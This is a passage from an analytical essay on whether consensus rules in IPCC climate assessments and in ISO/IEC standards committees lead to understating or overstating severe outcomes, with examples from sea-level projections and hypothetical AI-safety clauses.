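In their September 2007 commentary, Oppenheimer and colleagues used the sea-level range as their main example of what consensus can hide. They were concerned about structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a model contains the right processes. Running a model many times with different settings does not reveal it, and neither does comparing several models that all lack the same process. They argued that drafters who need agreement tend to set this uncertainty aside because everyone can accept the spread of model results. They pointed out that the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica, while the 2001 summary had given a number for its possible long-term contribution to sea-level rise. They said other methods were available, such as extrapolating from past observations or systematically asking experts for their probabilities.

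They also had a precedent in ozone research. From 1974 onwards, scientists projected ozone loss with models of reactions between gases. Most researchers had discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and the assessments played down that gap until 1985, when other scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The reactions on particles turned out to be the cause of the hole.

Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, described the mechanism more bluntly to Morgen Peck of *IEEE Spectrum*. He said that when drafters fall back on what everybody agrees on, they tend to leave out the disputed parts, where "the big, big changes could be". He also complained that the IPCC did not give the number and its limits together. That is a little unfair, since the table's column heading states the exclusion, but people did tend to quote the number without it.

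A few months earlier, the climate scientist James Hansen had made a related argument about scientists in general. In a court case, a lawyer for car manufacturers had challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly shared his view that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen could not name one on the spot, though he had sensed deep concern in private conversations. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) attributes the silence to a fear of "crying wolf" and to a belief that cautious scientists did better at winning research funds, though he concedes that he cannot prove this.

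Hansen's argument supports the case against consensus less than people often assume. If scientists are reticent even when they write alone, the agreement rule is not the cause. He also wrote that "reticence is fine for the IPCC", because its caution gave its conclusions authority, and he asked for a separate report from the US National Academy of Sciences to supplement the IPCC's work.

In January 2008, Solomon, Alley and three colleagues, all of whom had worked on the draft summary, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They wrote that the commentary contained "several misleading statements" and objected to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. According to Skeptical Science's summary of their case, the report had stated openly that there was no consensus on how much fast ice loss might contribute. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues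 replied in *Response* (2008) that a number in a prominent table carries more weight than a qualification in prose, and that people often cited the 59 cm maximum with no qualification.

The drafters had disclosed the gap, and anyone who read the whole page would have found it. But the critics were right that readers could miss it, as the news coverage had already shown. The charge of understatement is weak if judged by what the drafters believed, since they believed they did not know how much rapid ice loss would add, and said so. It is stronger if judged by the impression the table left on people who read only the numbers.

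### The rule, the deadline or the missing model?

The IPCC left out rapid ice loss in large part because it lacked a usable model. In the technical summary of the 2007 report, the IPCC authors wrote that models of key processes behind rapid ice loss did "not yet exist". Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said at the time that many people had wanted the group to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in at the IPCC". In later interviews with Brysse and colleagues or their co-workers, Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon said the decision was the best judgement possible with the information available. Their caution received some early support when a Greenland glacier that had sped up slowed down again.

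Even without a model of rapid ice loss, the authors could have given their illustrative figure for faster ice flow its own column in the table.

The deadline also mattered, because papers with rough estimates that did not depend on full ice-sheet models came out too late for the report. The writing team had seen some of the methods and findings but chose not to rely on them because of the rule that an assessment should be based on published literature. A single author who followed that rule might have written the same table.

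*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) provides the best evidence on the consensus rule itself. It draws on IPCC documents and interviews with the scientists involved, who never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The IPCC authors agreed that the earlier projections broke down mainly because of new data, and the researchers add that new writing teams and a new division of the report into chapters made the uncertainty look larger. This finding counts against the critics' theory, and it is more credible because one of the leading critics co-wrote the paper. It is not conclusive, since people may not notice a pressure they have come to accept. All three researchers also helped write the paper by Brysse and colleagues, so the research on this case comes largely from one small group.

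O'Reilly and colleagues also found that other IPCC authors had handled disagreement differently. Those who assessed how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide published the full, divergent range of plausible values. Working Group II, which covers the impacts of climate change, gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level, with a stated level of confidence. They all worked for the same organisation, under the same general procedures and in the same year. The comparison is imperfect because Working Group II's range covered the long term, not this century, but a requirement to agree seems unlikely by itself to have prevented Working Group I (the physical scientists) from publishing something similar.

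The omission therefore seems to have come mainly from the standard of evidence that a particular group of physical scientists applied when their models failed. Consensus also played a part, because the IPCC authors treated the lack of agreement among *experts in the field* as a reason to give no number. This has much the same effect as a 75% rule that blocks every sentence about a disputed probability. They could have agreed among themselves to report the disagreement, as O'Reilly and colleagues suggest. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who has often criticised the IPCC from the opposite direction, suggests the same in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She found no misconduct by the IPCC authors, and would have included every plausible scenario, even back-of-the-envelope ones, with a rough judgement of its likelihood.

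### Later reports and the observed sea

The IPCC kept its consensus procedures after 2007, and its sea-level projections rose. The table shows the projections for the highest emissions considered in each report. The starting years and scenarios differ, so differences of a few centimetres mean little.

| Report | Projected rise by 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Up to 0.88 m | Small allowance for Greenland, none for Antarctica |
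| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m (2090s) | Flow held at its recent rate, with a possible 0.1–0.2 m or more in the text |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | In the range, except for an Antarctic collapse that could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2019 | 0.61–1.10 m | In the range, with a larger contribution from Antarctica |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | In the range, with a separate warning that almost 2 m cannot be ruled out |

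Adding the chapter's full allowance for faster ice flow raises the 2007 figure to about 0.76 m, still well below the 2013 maximum. The 2021 report's middle estimate for intermediate emissions is 0.56 m, so what looked like the worst case in 2007 had become roughly the expected outcome of a milder scenario. The 2007 table was too low compared with later research. But the IPCC raised its estimates under the same agreement rule, once researchers had better models and more data. The 2021 warning about 2 m also shows that a consensus body can publish a severe outcome even when its members have little confidence in it.

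In 2013, experts' upper estimates of sea-level rise were probably still higher than the IPCC's. In a survey that RealClimate (2013) reported that November, scientists estimated the level that the sea would stay below with 95% probability in 2100 under a high-emission scenario. About half (51%) put it at 1.5 m or higher, and 27% at 2 m or higher. The 0.98 m in that year's IPCC report isn't directly comparable, because it is the top of a "likely" range, which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value falls outside it. A coastal engineer who needed a safe upper limit could therefore have used the survey's estimates but not the report's main range.

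The IPCC's central estimates of sea-level rise have so far been more accurate than its critics might expect. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison of the panel's mid-1990s projections with three decades of satellite data. heise online's *Climate change* reports that the projected rise was 8 cm and the observed rise was 9 cm. But the ice sheets contributed 2 cm more than projected. If the total was only 1 cm too low, the other contributions must have been projected about 1 cm too high, so the forecast was accurate partly because its errors offset each other. According to Brysse and colleagues, the 2001 report was less accurate, projecting a rise of less than 2 mm a year when the measured rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm.

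The rate of sea-level rise is more revealing than the total. The 2007 report's central estimate for the 2090s, under a mid-range emissions scenario, was 3.8 mm a year. The World Meteorological Organization puts the average for 2015 to 2024 at 4.7 mm a year. The report cautioned that natural variability could shift any single decade's average by about 1 mm a year, which would account for most of the difference, but the sea has reached the rate projected for the 2090s about seventy years early.

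None of this tests the extreme outcomes in dispute. Hansen's illustration of his fears had ice sheets contributing 1 cm in the decade from 2005 and doubling that contribution every ten years, for a total of about 5 m by 2095. After two decades, that path gives 3 cm, which is nearly indistinguishable from the 2 cm given by a steady 1 cm per decade. Modelling has not settled the question either. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises an April 2026 paper in a Royal Society journal, which found that ice-sheet models still cannot adequately capture some processes and that governments may need to plan for at least 1 m of sea-level rise this century.

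## Do climate assessments as a whole understate or overstate severe outcomes?

The 2007 sea-level range is a single case, and critics may have picked it because it suits their argument. Other researchers have looked for a pattern across many climate assessments. Some conclude that the IPCC understates severe outcomes, others that it overstates them. These conclusions do not necessarily contradict each other, because the researchers have mostly examined different stages of the IPCC's work and judged them by different standards.

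### The least-drama hypothesis

In 2013, Brysse and colleagues proposed that scientists tend toward caution, which they called erring "on the side of least drama". On this hypothesis, scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. The hypothesis attributes this unintended bias to professional values such as restraint and dispassion, which make a dramatic result feel slightly improper. Fear of being wrong would produce the same bias only if scientists feared exaggeration more than understatement, because a projection can be too low as easily as too high.

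Brysse and colleagues collected other researchers' comparisons of the IPCC's reports with later evidence. Their main example was sea level, which had risen faster than most of the reports projected. The table lists the others, with a record that stops in 2012.

| Subject | What the comparisons showed | Lean of the IPCC reports |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | The 1990 report projected too much warming; the next three, taken together, matched observations | None after 1990 |
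| Arctic summer sea ice | The 2007 minimum was below the IPCC's worst case, and 2012 set another record | Too mild |
| Ocean heat | The surface ocean took up 50% more heat from 1963 to 2003 than earlier calculations had suggested | Too mild |
| Rainfall | Rain intensified in already wet regions faster than predicted | Too mild |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | Emissions followed the highest scenarios until the financial crisis | Reality matched the worst case |
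| Hurricanes | Ten experts who reviewed the evidence in 2010 were slightly more cautious than the IPCC | Slightly severe, if anything |
| Thawing permafrost | No IPCC projection included the greenhouse gases it could release | Omitted |

Only the 1990 temperature projection in the table looks like a clear exaggeration, and several other entries suggest understatement. But the entries are not all independent, because the reviews that Brysse and colleagues relied on used much of the same data, and some of the errors share a cause. For example, water expands as it warms, so an ocean that absorbs more heat than expected also rises more than expected. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they covered a small part of climate projections, and that a climate that responds nonlinearly could exceed forecasts even if the forecasters were unbiased.

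The temperature record fits the hypothesis poorly. The comparison in the table comes from a 2008 paper by Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who later became one of the hypothesis's sharpest critics. Another team found that the world warmed by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the range that the IPCC published in 2001 and so suggests a slight underestimate at most. If climate scientists in general were averse to drama, one would expect their temperature projections, the best-known numbers in the field, to be too low as well. Perhaps they were not because models simulated temperature fairly well, which left IPCC authors little room for judgement. They had much more room with ice sheets and permafrost, which the models simulated poorly or left out.

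Permafrost shows how much an omission can matter. It holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. Drafters could not say how much would escape, and the projections assumed that none would. According to Brysse and colleagues, the 2007 report also did little to explore what extreme climate sensitivity would mean. A large set of runs with simplified models gave a probability of almost 5% that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 8°C.

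### Fear of crying wolf

Between 2008 and 2011, members of the same team interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle", and that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios had been worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, a contributor to the second and third IPCC reports, thought that every report had underemphasised more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed industry's attacks on Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

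Shanklin's remark is rare evidence of what scientists privately believed, which is the most direct way to judge whether an assessment understates or overstates severe outcomes. But it is one man's recollection and includes no figures. Both men also described a fear of attack from outside, which would affect a scientist writing alone as well as a panel that had to agree.

An episode from 1992 shows why scientists might have that fear. In January, a NASA mission found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical involved in ozone destruction, above the Arctic. On 3 February, the agency warned in a press release that a major ozone hole could open there in the spring. The chemistry was right, but the late winter was warmer than expected, so the icy cloud particles on which the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf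 for ideological reasons, the *Wall Street Journal* called the affair a blow to NASA's credibility, and a scientist at another US agency compared the work to Chicken Little. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole did open in the winter of 2010–2011, after an unusually long cold spell, and it was comparable to the Antarctic holes of some years.

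Brysse and colleagues say they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too mild. If scientists are penalized that much more for alarm than for mildness, caution is sensible for their careers. But the episode began with scientists who did sound an alarm, and it involved press releases rather than a negotiated text.

In the team's other historical example, the scientists had no joint report to agree on and faced no industry pressure. Many palaeontologists in the 1980s and 1990s resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. One palaeontologist, Dale Russell, wrote that his colleagues favoured the hypothesis that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". So the evidence for the least-drama hypothesis, taken at face value, mostly points to the culture of science as the cause.

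Brysse and colleagues suggest that the bias may be stronger in groups than in individuals, and that groups seeking consensus avoid dramatic outcomes in particular instead of trimming outliers at both ends. They based this mainly on the West Antarctic case and asked for more research.

### Thirty-eight assessments and one ice sheet

*Assessing Extreme Outcomes* (Patt 1997) comes closer to testing the role of agreement than later, more famous studies do. It examined 38 climate assessments from 1981 to 1997 and recorded whether each one left out a rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, mentioned it without a balanced account, or explained both the theory and its likelihood.

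Patt then sorted the assessments by purpose. Panels such as the IPCC and the US National Research Council wanted agreement among experts from many fields and interests. Advisers, such as a consultant briefing insurers, wrote for the organisation that paid them. Environmental and industry advocates wrote to persuade outsiders.

His predictions started from research showing that people tend either to ignore very small probabilities or to inflate them, depending on how the risk is presented. A panel that needs agreement then has two reasons to avoid discussing the ice sheet's collapse. Its members will disagree over whether to present it as a grave threat or a remote curiosity, and a misreading by the public could draw the whole report into controversy. An adviser has reason to discuss the collapse, because a client who might misunderstand the risk needs it explained, although an adviser hired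 to compare policy tools would reasonably skip it. He expected advocates on both sides to bring it up, since environmental groups gain by magnifying the risk and their opponents gain by suggesting that the case for action rests on something so improbable.

After controlling for each assessment's length and year, Patt found a significant link between purpose and treatment, in the direction that he had predicted. The assessments that sought agreement were the ones inclined to say nothing. (A journal version appeared as *Extreme outcomes* (1999).)

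A strength of this design is that all the writers were dealing with the same ice sheet and, in any given year, could read the same papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Thin evidence therefore cannot by itself explain why some kinds of assessment covered the collapse and others did not. It is also hard to blame a general reticence among researchers, because scientists were regularly publishing on the collapse.

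Patt's study is limited because he did the sorting and grading himself, the sample was small, and he studied only one risk. The panels also differed from the advisers in more than their need to agree, since they were larger, relied on volunteers and included people with a stake in the result. Leaving the collapse out was also not obviously wrong. By 1997 most new research suggested that the ice sheet was stable, and the glaciologist Charles Bentley put the chance of a rapid collapse in the next century or two at around 0.1%. For a 5 m rise, that chance adds half a centimetre to the expected sea level. Flood damage probably grows faster than the height of the water, so the expected harm would be worse than half a centimetre suggests, but it is still understandable that a panel with limited space might leave it out. Patt's study is the best evidence that the search for agreement keeps an extreme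 outcome out of a text, but it shows panels omitting the outcome entirely rather than giving a lower estimate of it.

### Hesitant words and missing degrees

The IPCC uses standard terms to express how certain its findings are. It rates confidence from very low to very high, and it uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Researchers who counted these terms in the physical-science volume of the fifth assessment, from 2013, found that the average confidence was only medium and the average likelihood only "likely". They called the tone remarkably conservative and attributed it to the IPCC's guidance, the complexity of the science and the political disputes around it.

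An average confidence rating of "medium" would be a bias only if the evidence justified "high", and we can't determine that by counting words. An assessment can also describe a severe outcome in cautious language, as the IPCC did when it warned, with low confidence, of a 2 m rise in sea level.

The terms may cause more trouble for readers. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* reports an experiment with undergraduate science students which confirmed that the IPCC uses these words differently from ordinary readers. As a result, people may underestimate the probability of the largest impacts. Policymakers could then give a risk too little weight even if drafters had reported it in full by their own definitions. Any author who used the same vocabulary would have this problem, even without needing a panel's agreement.

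In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues compared how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming with how probable that level is. They concluded that the reports give far too much space to 1.5°C and 2°C and severely neglect 3°C and above. A follow-up extended the count to April 2022. It found that mentions were split about evenly between temperatures above and below 2°C in the first four assessments, but only 14% were above 2°C in the sixth, when one forecast put warming by 2100 at between 2.1 and 3.9°C. The reports may neglect high warming even more than these counts suggest, because a check of sample passages showed that most mentions of temperatures above 4°C referred to something other than global warming, such as local heat.

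The obvious explanation for the focus on lower warming is the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments set goals of 1.5 and 2°C. The IPCC then wrote a special report on 1.5°C. Removing that report from the count changes little, but the goals shaped the other reports too. Some critics think the count isn't evidence of neglect, since a sentence about how to stay below 2°C is about policy. They also note that much of the research on climate impacts assumes the highest emissions scenario, which implies about 4.3°C of warming, and that mentions of this scenario rose by about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments. The same reports can therefore appear to neglect high warming or to be preoccupied with it, depending on what one counts. Neither count isolates the effect of the agreement rule. An author working alone would also have been drawn towards 1.5°C, because governments chose the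 question.

### Summaries more severe than their source

The strongest evidence that climate summaries lean towards severe outcomes is recent. Each Summary for Policymakers has a longer companion, the Technical Summary, which governments do not approve line by line. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to compare about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six assessments since 1990 and from ten large American and British news outlets. They found that the Summary for Policymakers leans towards the more severe end of the Technical Summary, and that newspapers lean towards the more severe end of the Summary for Policymakers. The pattern was similar in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

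In both steps, the claims stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepts. Most of the shift came from stressing the larger impacts within a range. For instance, if the Technical Summary gave a loss of 10 to 30%, the later text might say "up to 30%". Dropping words of uncertainty contributed less, and choosing worst-case emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing.

The effect is modest. According to Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, three models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored each pair from −2 to +2, with positive scores for a shift towards the severe end. Across the six assessments, the step to the Summary for Policymakers scored between 4% and 13% of the maximum, and newspapers added another 5 to 9%. A score of 13% is an average of 0.26 points, which would result if 26 claims in every 100 moved one point towards the severe end and the rest didn't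 move. At 4%, only 8 in 100 would move. But the average was positive in every assessment, and it was higher in the last three than in the first three.

The scores are only as reliable as language models' judgment of severity, and *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that judgment. In its experiment, four other models rated the severity of Chinese news headlines on a five-point scale. Headlines that combined emotional wording with an approximate quantity were rated 0.65 to 0.88 points higher than neutral versions. Showing the models the full article cut this bias by 54 to 80%. The task and scale were different, so the numbers do not transfer directly. Still, if an IPCC summary is simply punchier than its technical source, a model might read some of that as severity, and a shift of only a quarter of a point would account for the difference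 in scores.

All three models could react to punchy prose in the same way, so using three does not fully resolve this concern. Gemini's scores were consistently lower than those of the other two, but in the same direction. In a separate test, GPT models rated climate impacts with more confidence than IPCC experts had, and the gap widened when researchers told the models to act as climate scientists. It would help to have people score a sample of pairs without knowing which text was which, and to have the data files, which Pielke notes were not yet available.

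Even if every score is right, emphasising the top of a range is not always a fault. Most of the expected harm may lie there, and a policymaker planning sea defences needs the upper figure more than the middle one. But the summary is still more severe than its source, even though more than a hundred governments must approve it, which counts against the claim that agreement makes texts milder. Similarly, the warning about ice in the 2007 summary became stronger during the final session in Paris.

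The comparison does not isolate the effect of the approval rule either. A summary has to leave most things out, and its authors, who write a full draft before governments negotiate over it, naturally keep what matters to policymakers. Measuring the effect of the negotiation would require scoring that draft against the approved text, pair by pair.

### The dispute over the extreme scenario

Climate projections depend on emissions scenarios, which are assumed paths for future greenhouse gases. The highest path in recent IPCC reports is RCP8.5 or, in its newer version, SSP5-8.5. In the sixth assessment, projected warming by 2100 ranged from 1.4°C in the lowest scenario to 4.4°C in SSP5-8.5. Each figure assumes a different emissions path, so they do not form a probability range, though readers easily take them for one.

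Pielke argues that heavy use of this scenario has made climate research look more alarming for decades, though he does not allege misconduct at any step. He says the scientists who design scenarios included it because it was useful to modellers, whether or not it was plausible. Other researchers used it because it was available and often suited their purposes. IPCC authors then summarised the resulting literature, as their job required, and many readers came to see an extreme path as "business as usual".

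Stronger climate policy and cheaper renewable energy have since made the path look unlikely, and it is now used in political attacks on climate science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, reports that scientists outside the UN climate group, the IPCC, proposed an updated set of scenarios, and that President Trump falsely said the group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" its earlier science. *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, from the progressive advocacy group Media Matters, also calls Trump's portrayal false but attributes the change to the IPCC itself, which does not match Yandell's account.

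Some critics go further and say that implausible scenarios produce exaggerated projections of warming. Veronika Eyring, a climate modeller, told Carbon Brief that the sixth assessment used observations to correct for models that simulate too much or too little past warming. That is a good answer to the charge that the models are too sensitive, but it does not address whether carbon dioxide emissions will ever be as high as those scenarios assume.

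The emissions entry in the 2013 table also looks weaker now, because a decade of rapid emissions growth turned out to be a poor guide to the rest of the century. Brysse and colleagues thought the entry fit their pattern because emissions had followed the worst-case scenario in the years before the financial crisis, though they noted that the scenarios were not meant for short-term forecasting.

Anyone interested in tail risk still has to study unlikely scenarios, and slow carbon releases from soils or a higher climate sensitivity could bring the same temperatures with lower emissions. The mistake was to present this scenario as the expected future, and the IPCC made that easier by not attaching probabilities to its scenarios. Naming a risk without quantifying it can therefore lead readers to overestimate it as well as underestimate it. Consensus rules had little to do with this mistake, because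 researchers had chosen the scenario and written thousands of pages about it before any panel met to agree on a text. The panels did not correct the mistake, however.

### Does the 2026 study refute the least-drama hypothesis?

Pielke says that the findings of Galiani and colleagues "comprehensively" refute the claim that climate scientists "purposely underplay their findings". The hypothesis that Brysse and colleagues put forward was about an unintended bias, so even a perfect refutation of deliberate understatement would miss most of it. (Shanklin's remark about best guesses does come close to describing something deliberate.)

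A larger problem is that the two studies made different comparisons. Galiani and colleagues compared one IPCC text with another, while Brysse and colleagues compared the IPCC's projections with what happened. A newspaper that reported in 2007 that the sea could rise by 59 cm would count as shifting towards the severe end, because 59 cm was the top of the published range. Critics were complaining at the same time that 59 cm was too low, because the range left out rapid ice loss. The newspaper's report could therefore be more severe than the IPCC's range as a whole and still understate the possible rise. The 2007 assessment is the one whose Summary for Policymakers scored as most severe compared with its Technical Summary, and it is also the one that critics of consensus cite most often.

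Matched pairs also cannot reveal the kind of omission that Patt found. If drafters cut a warning completely, the summary contains no claim to match with the original, so the models can detect only changes of emphasis in the claims that remain.

Laying the stages in order makes it easier to see what each study covers.

| Stage | Evidence | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing emissions scenarios | Heavy use of a path that now looks unlikely | More severe |
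| Deciding which physical processes to include | No rapid ice loss in the 2007 range, no permafrost in early projections | Milder |
| Writing chapters and condensing them into a Technical Summary | Hesitant wording, but no scored comparison | Unclear |
| Writing the Summary for Policymakers | A shift of 4 to 13% of the maximum | More severe |
| Reporting in newspapers | A further 5 to 9% | More severe |

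Pielke counts seven stages between the choice of scenarios and press coverage, and says the study measured only two of the transitions. He still treats its result as a minimum because he assumes the other stages add to the exaggeration. The scenarios may well have added to it, but the missing physical processes reduced it. Nobody has put the two effects on a common scale, so the total exaggeration could be higher or lower than the part the study measured.

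The 2026 study seriously weakens one part of the least-drama hypothesis, the suggestion that groups and consensus processes are especially prone to avoiding drama. If that were generally true, the text with the most demanding approval process should be the mildest, but Galiani and colleagues found the reverse in all six assessments. The suggestion can still hold only if the avoidance happens earlier, when a chapter team decides what it can quantify. That is a reasonable reading of the ice-sheet case, but those teams were applying a standard of evidence at least as much as a rule about agreement.

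### What governments do to the text

Governments do remove statements from climate assessments. According to *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, countries that produce fossil fuels successfully lobbied during the approval of the sixth assessment to delete references to the need to phase those fuels out. When the United Arab Emirates was later criticized over the issue, a spokesperson for the UN climate summit said that the country was simply "quoting the science". The rule requiring agreement had let a minority delete a statement, and its absence was then used to defend a country's position. However, the deleted statement was about policy and would have cost the objectors money. The case is weaker evidence about how governments treat warnings of a remote catastrophe, where fewer of them have such a direct interest.

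Most changes happen before the final session, when governments send in written comments and the authors decide which to accept. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied this stage for the 2022 summary on cutting emissions. The summary's authors were more likely to accept a government's comment when someone on the team for that section worked in that government's country. The pattern was equally strong for requests to add and to delete text, and it led to substantive changes.

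Crippa and Bayer suspect that career incentives, rather than government pressure, lead IPCC authors to favour their home government's comments. Scientists employed by a government, who should be the easiest to pressure, did not seem to favour its comments. An author who gets on well with the home government may win appointments, or see research money go to a favoured topic. In their survey of 225 IPCC authors, almost two-thirds said a main reason for joining was to become more visible as an expert, and 26% mentioned hopes of a future academic or political post.

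An experiment within the survey did not support this. The researchers asked authors to judge government comments, randomly varying which country each comment was attributed to, and found no favouritism towards the home country. They argue that bias would have been harder to hide in the experiment than in a real writing team, because each author decided alone and could not appeal to the underlying report. This may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Authors might also accept comments from home without favouring their country, because officials and scientists in one country tend to read the same studies and worry about the same problems, which would make the comments sound sensible to them.

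Whatever the cause, the effect gives more influence to countries that supply many authors, which could make warnings stronger or weaker depending on what those countries want. Having nobody on the writing team would make it harder for a low-lying island state to get a warning strengthened, or for an oil producer to get one removed.

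## How do ISO, IEC and IEEE committees decide what goes into a standard?

Standards committees, like the IPCC, settle most of the text through written comments before any vote. The voting thresholds are public, so outsiders can calculate how many objectors it takes to stop a draft. It is much harder for them to find out which sentences a committee dropped to keep the objectors' support.

ISO and IEC write their AI standards together, in a joint committee called SC 42. Each member country is represented by a national body, which has one vote. National bodies that join a committee as full participants, called P-members, have a duty to vote, and others can follow the work as observers. The 21st edition of the ISO/IEC directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedures and is the first to give both organisations a single set of rules.

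### From proposal to publication

A standard begins as a proposal, for example from a national body, and the P-members vote on it by correspondence. Two-thirds of those voting must support it, and four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must promise to send experts. The proposal also sets the scope, and drafters need another two-thirds vote to widen it later. An expert who wants to add loss of control to a standard on data quality must therefore win over a large majority before anyone discusses the wording. For emerging technologies that are not yet ready for a standard, a committee can open a preliminary project with no target date, but the project lapses unless it leads to a proposal within 24 months.

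Next, a working group of experts writes a draft and revises it until the group reaches consensus. The committee's secretariat sends this committee draft to the national bodies, which have at least eight weeks to comment. ISO/IEC describe this as the principal stage for taking comments into account, yet it normally involves no ballot. The chair judges whether the P-members agree, and the committee circulates new drafts until they do or it drops the project.

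All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs changes, the committee can put a final draft to a second vote, which lasts six weeks. Nobody can make technical changes to the final draft, so the committee holds comments on it until the next review. That review may be up to five years away for a first edition, although the committee can start a revision sooner.

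The directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide, case by case, who the concerned interests are and whether the objectors are an important part of them. If not, the leaders record the objection and carry on. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objectors can appeal. A chair who is unsure whether there is a consensus can settle it with a two-thirds vote of the P-members.

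This gives the chair a lot of discretion. If two academics fear a catastrophe and two companies do not want to pay for a safety test, the chair might reasonably see the companies as the more important interest, since they would have to carry out the test.

### When 70% support is not enough

In both the enquiry vote and the approval vote, a draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those of other national bodies, are negative. Abstentions do not count.

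Suppose 40 P-members vote 28 to 12 in favor of a draft, and four other national bodies also vote yes. The draft has 70% support among P-members, which meets the first condition, but it fails because 12 of the 44 votes, or 27.3%, are negative. The table shows how little would have to change for it to pass.

| Votes | Negative share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 to 12, and four other bodies vote yes | 12 of 44 (27.3%) | Fails |
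| One objector abstains | 11 of 43 (25.6%) | Fails |
| One objector switches to yes | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | Passes |
| Two objectors abstain | 10 of 42 (23.8%) | Passes |
| Eight other bodies vote yes instead of four | 12 of 48 (25.0%) | Passes |

When only P-members vote, the second condition is the stricter one, so a draft needs at least 75% approval. SC 42 had 45 P-members and 25 observers when Roberts and Ziosi described it. If all the P-members and no observers voted, 12 P-members could stop a draft by voting against it. If all 25 observers also voted in favour, stopping it would take 16 P-members.

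Twelve national bodies could block a draft they thought ignored loss of control as easily as one they thought alarmist. Bodies worried about loss of control would gain less from blocking a draft, however, because its failure would leave companies free to carry on as before.

### Why disputed clauses go before the ballot

National bodies vote on the whole document, and they cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes. Suppose a draft requires developers to test whether a system resists shutdown. Twelve of the 40 P-members would reject any draft with this clause. The other 28 want the clause but would accept the standard without it. The obvious way for the project leader to save the project is to remove the clause. To keep it in, at least 11 of the 28 would have to credibly threaten to vote down a standard they mostly like, after years of work on it.

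The timetable adds to the pressure. ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A nine-month argument uses up a quarter of the 36 months, which is a bigger problem for people who want a standard than for people who would be content without one.

The group that has to be persuaded may also be very small. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that large companies solve a problem "before it comes to the table" by sending their best people to a few national committees and repeating the message elsewhere.

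The count excludes negative votes submitted without technical comments. In the example above, the draft would pass if two of the 12 objectors gave no technical comments. If a national body's comments are not clearly technical, the committee has to discuss them with that body, and an unresolved case goes to a higher board.

The rule is useful because a country can't block a standard out of commercial rivalry without finding a technical argument, and because the committee learns what would change the country's mind. But it suits some objections better than others. "No validated test for shutdown resistance exists" is already a technical comment, and may well be true. "This standard ignores a disaster that has never happened" becomes one only when somebody turns it into a proposed clause, with a method that others can criticise. A national body worried about such a disaster can do that work,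 but it needs experts who know the subject.

Committees must respond to every comment, and the secretariat circulates the comments to the members. These records may include a country's request for a warning about loss of control and the drafters' reasons for declining it. They would show whether objections or a lack of interest had kept the subject out. But the records circulate inside the committees, so outsiders usually cannot check which it was.

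### Lower thresholds for other documents

ISO and IEC also publish documents that are easier to approve than a full standard.

| Document | Votes needed to publish | Can contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and at most a quarter of all votes negative | Yes |
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Yes |
| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of P-members voting | Yes, but it expires after six years at most |
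| Technical Report | Simple majority of P-members voting | No |

The draft that failed with 28 votes for and 12 against would pass as a Technical Specification. The directives allow this option when a draft fails its ballot or when a committee cannot resolve its technical disputes in time. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority. If all 40 P-members voted, 21 could publish one with a mandatory shutdown test over the objections of the other 19, as long as it did not conflict with an existing International Standard.

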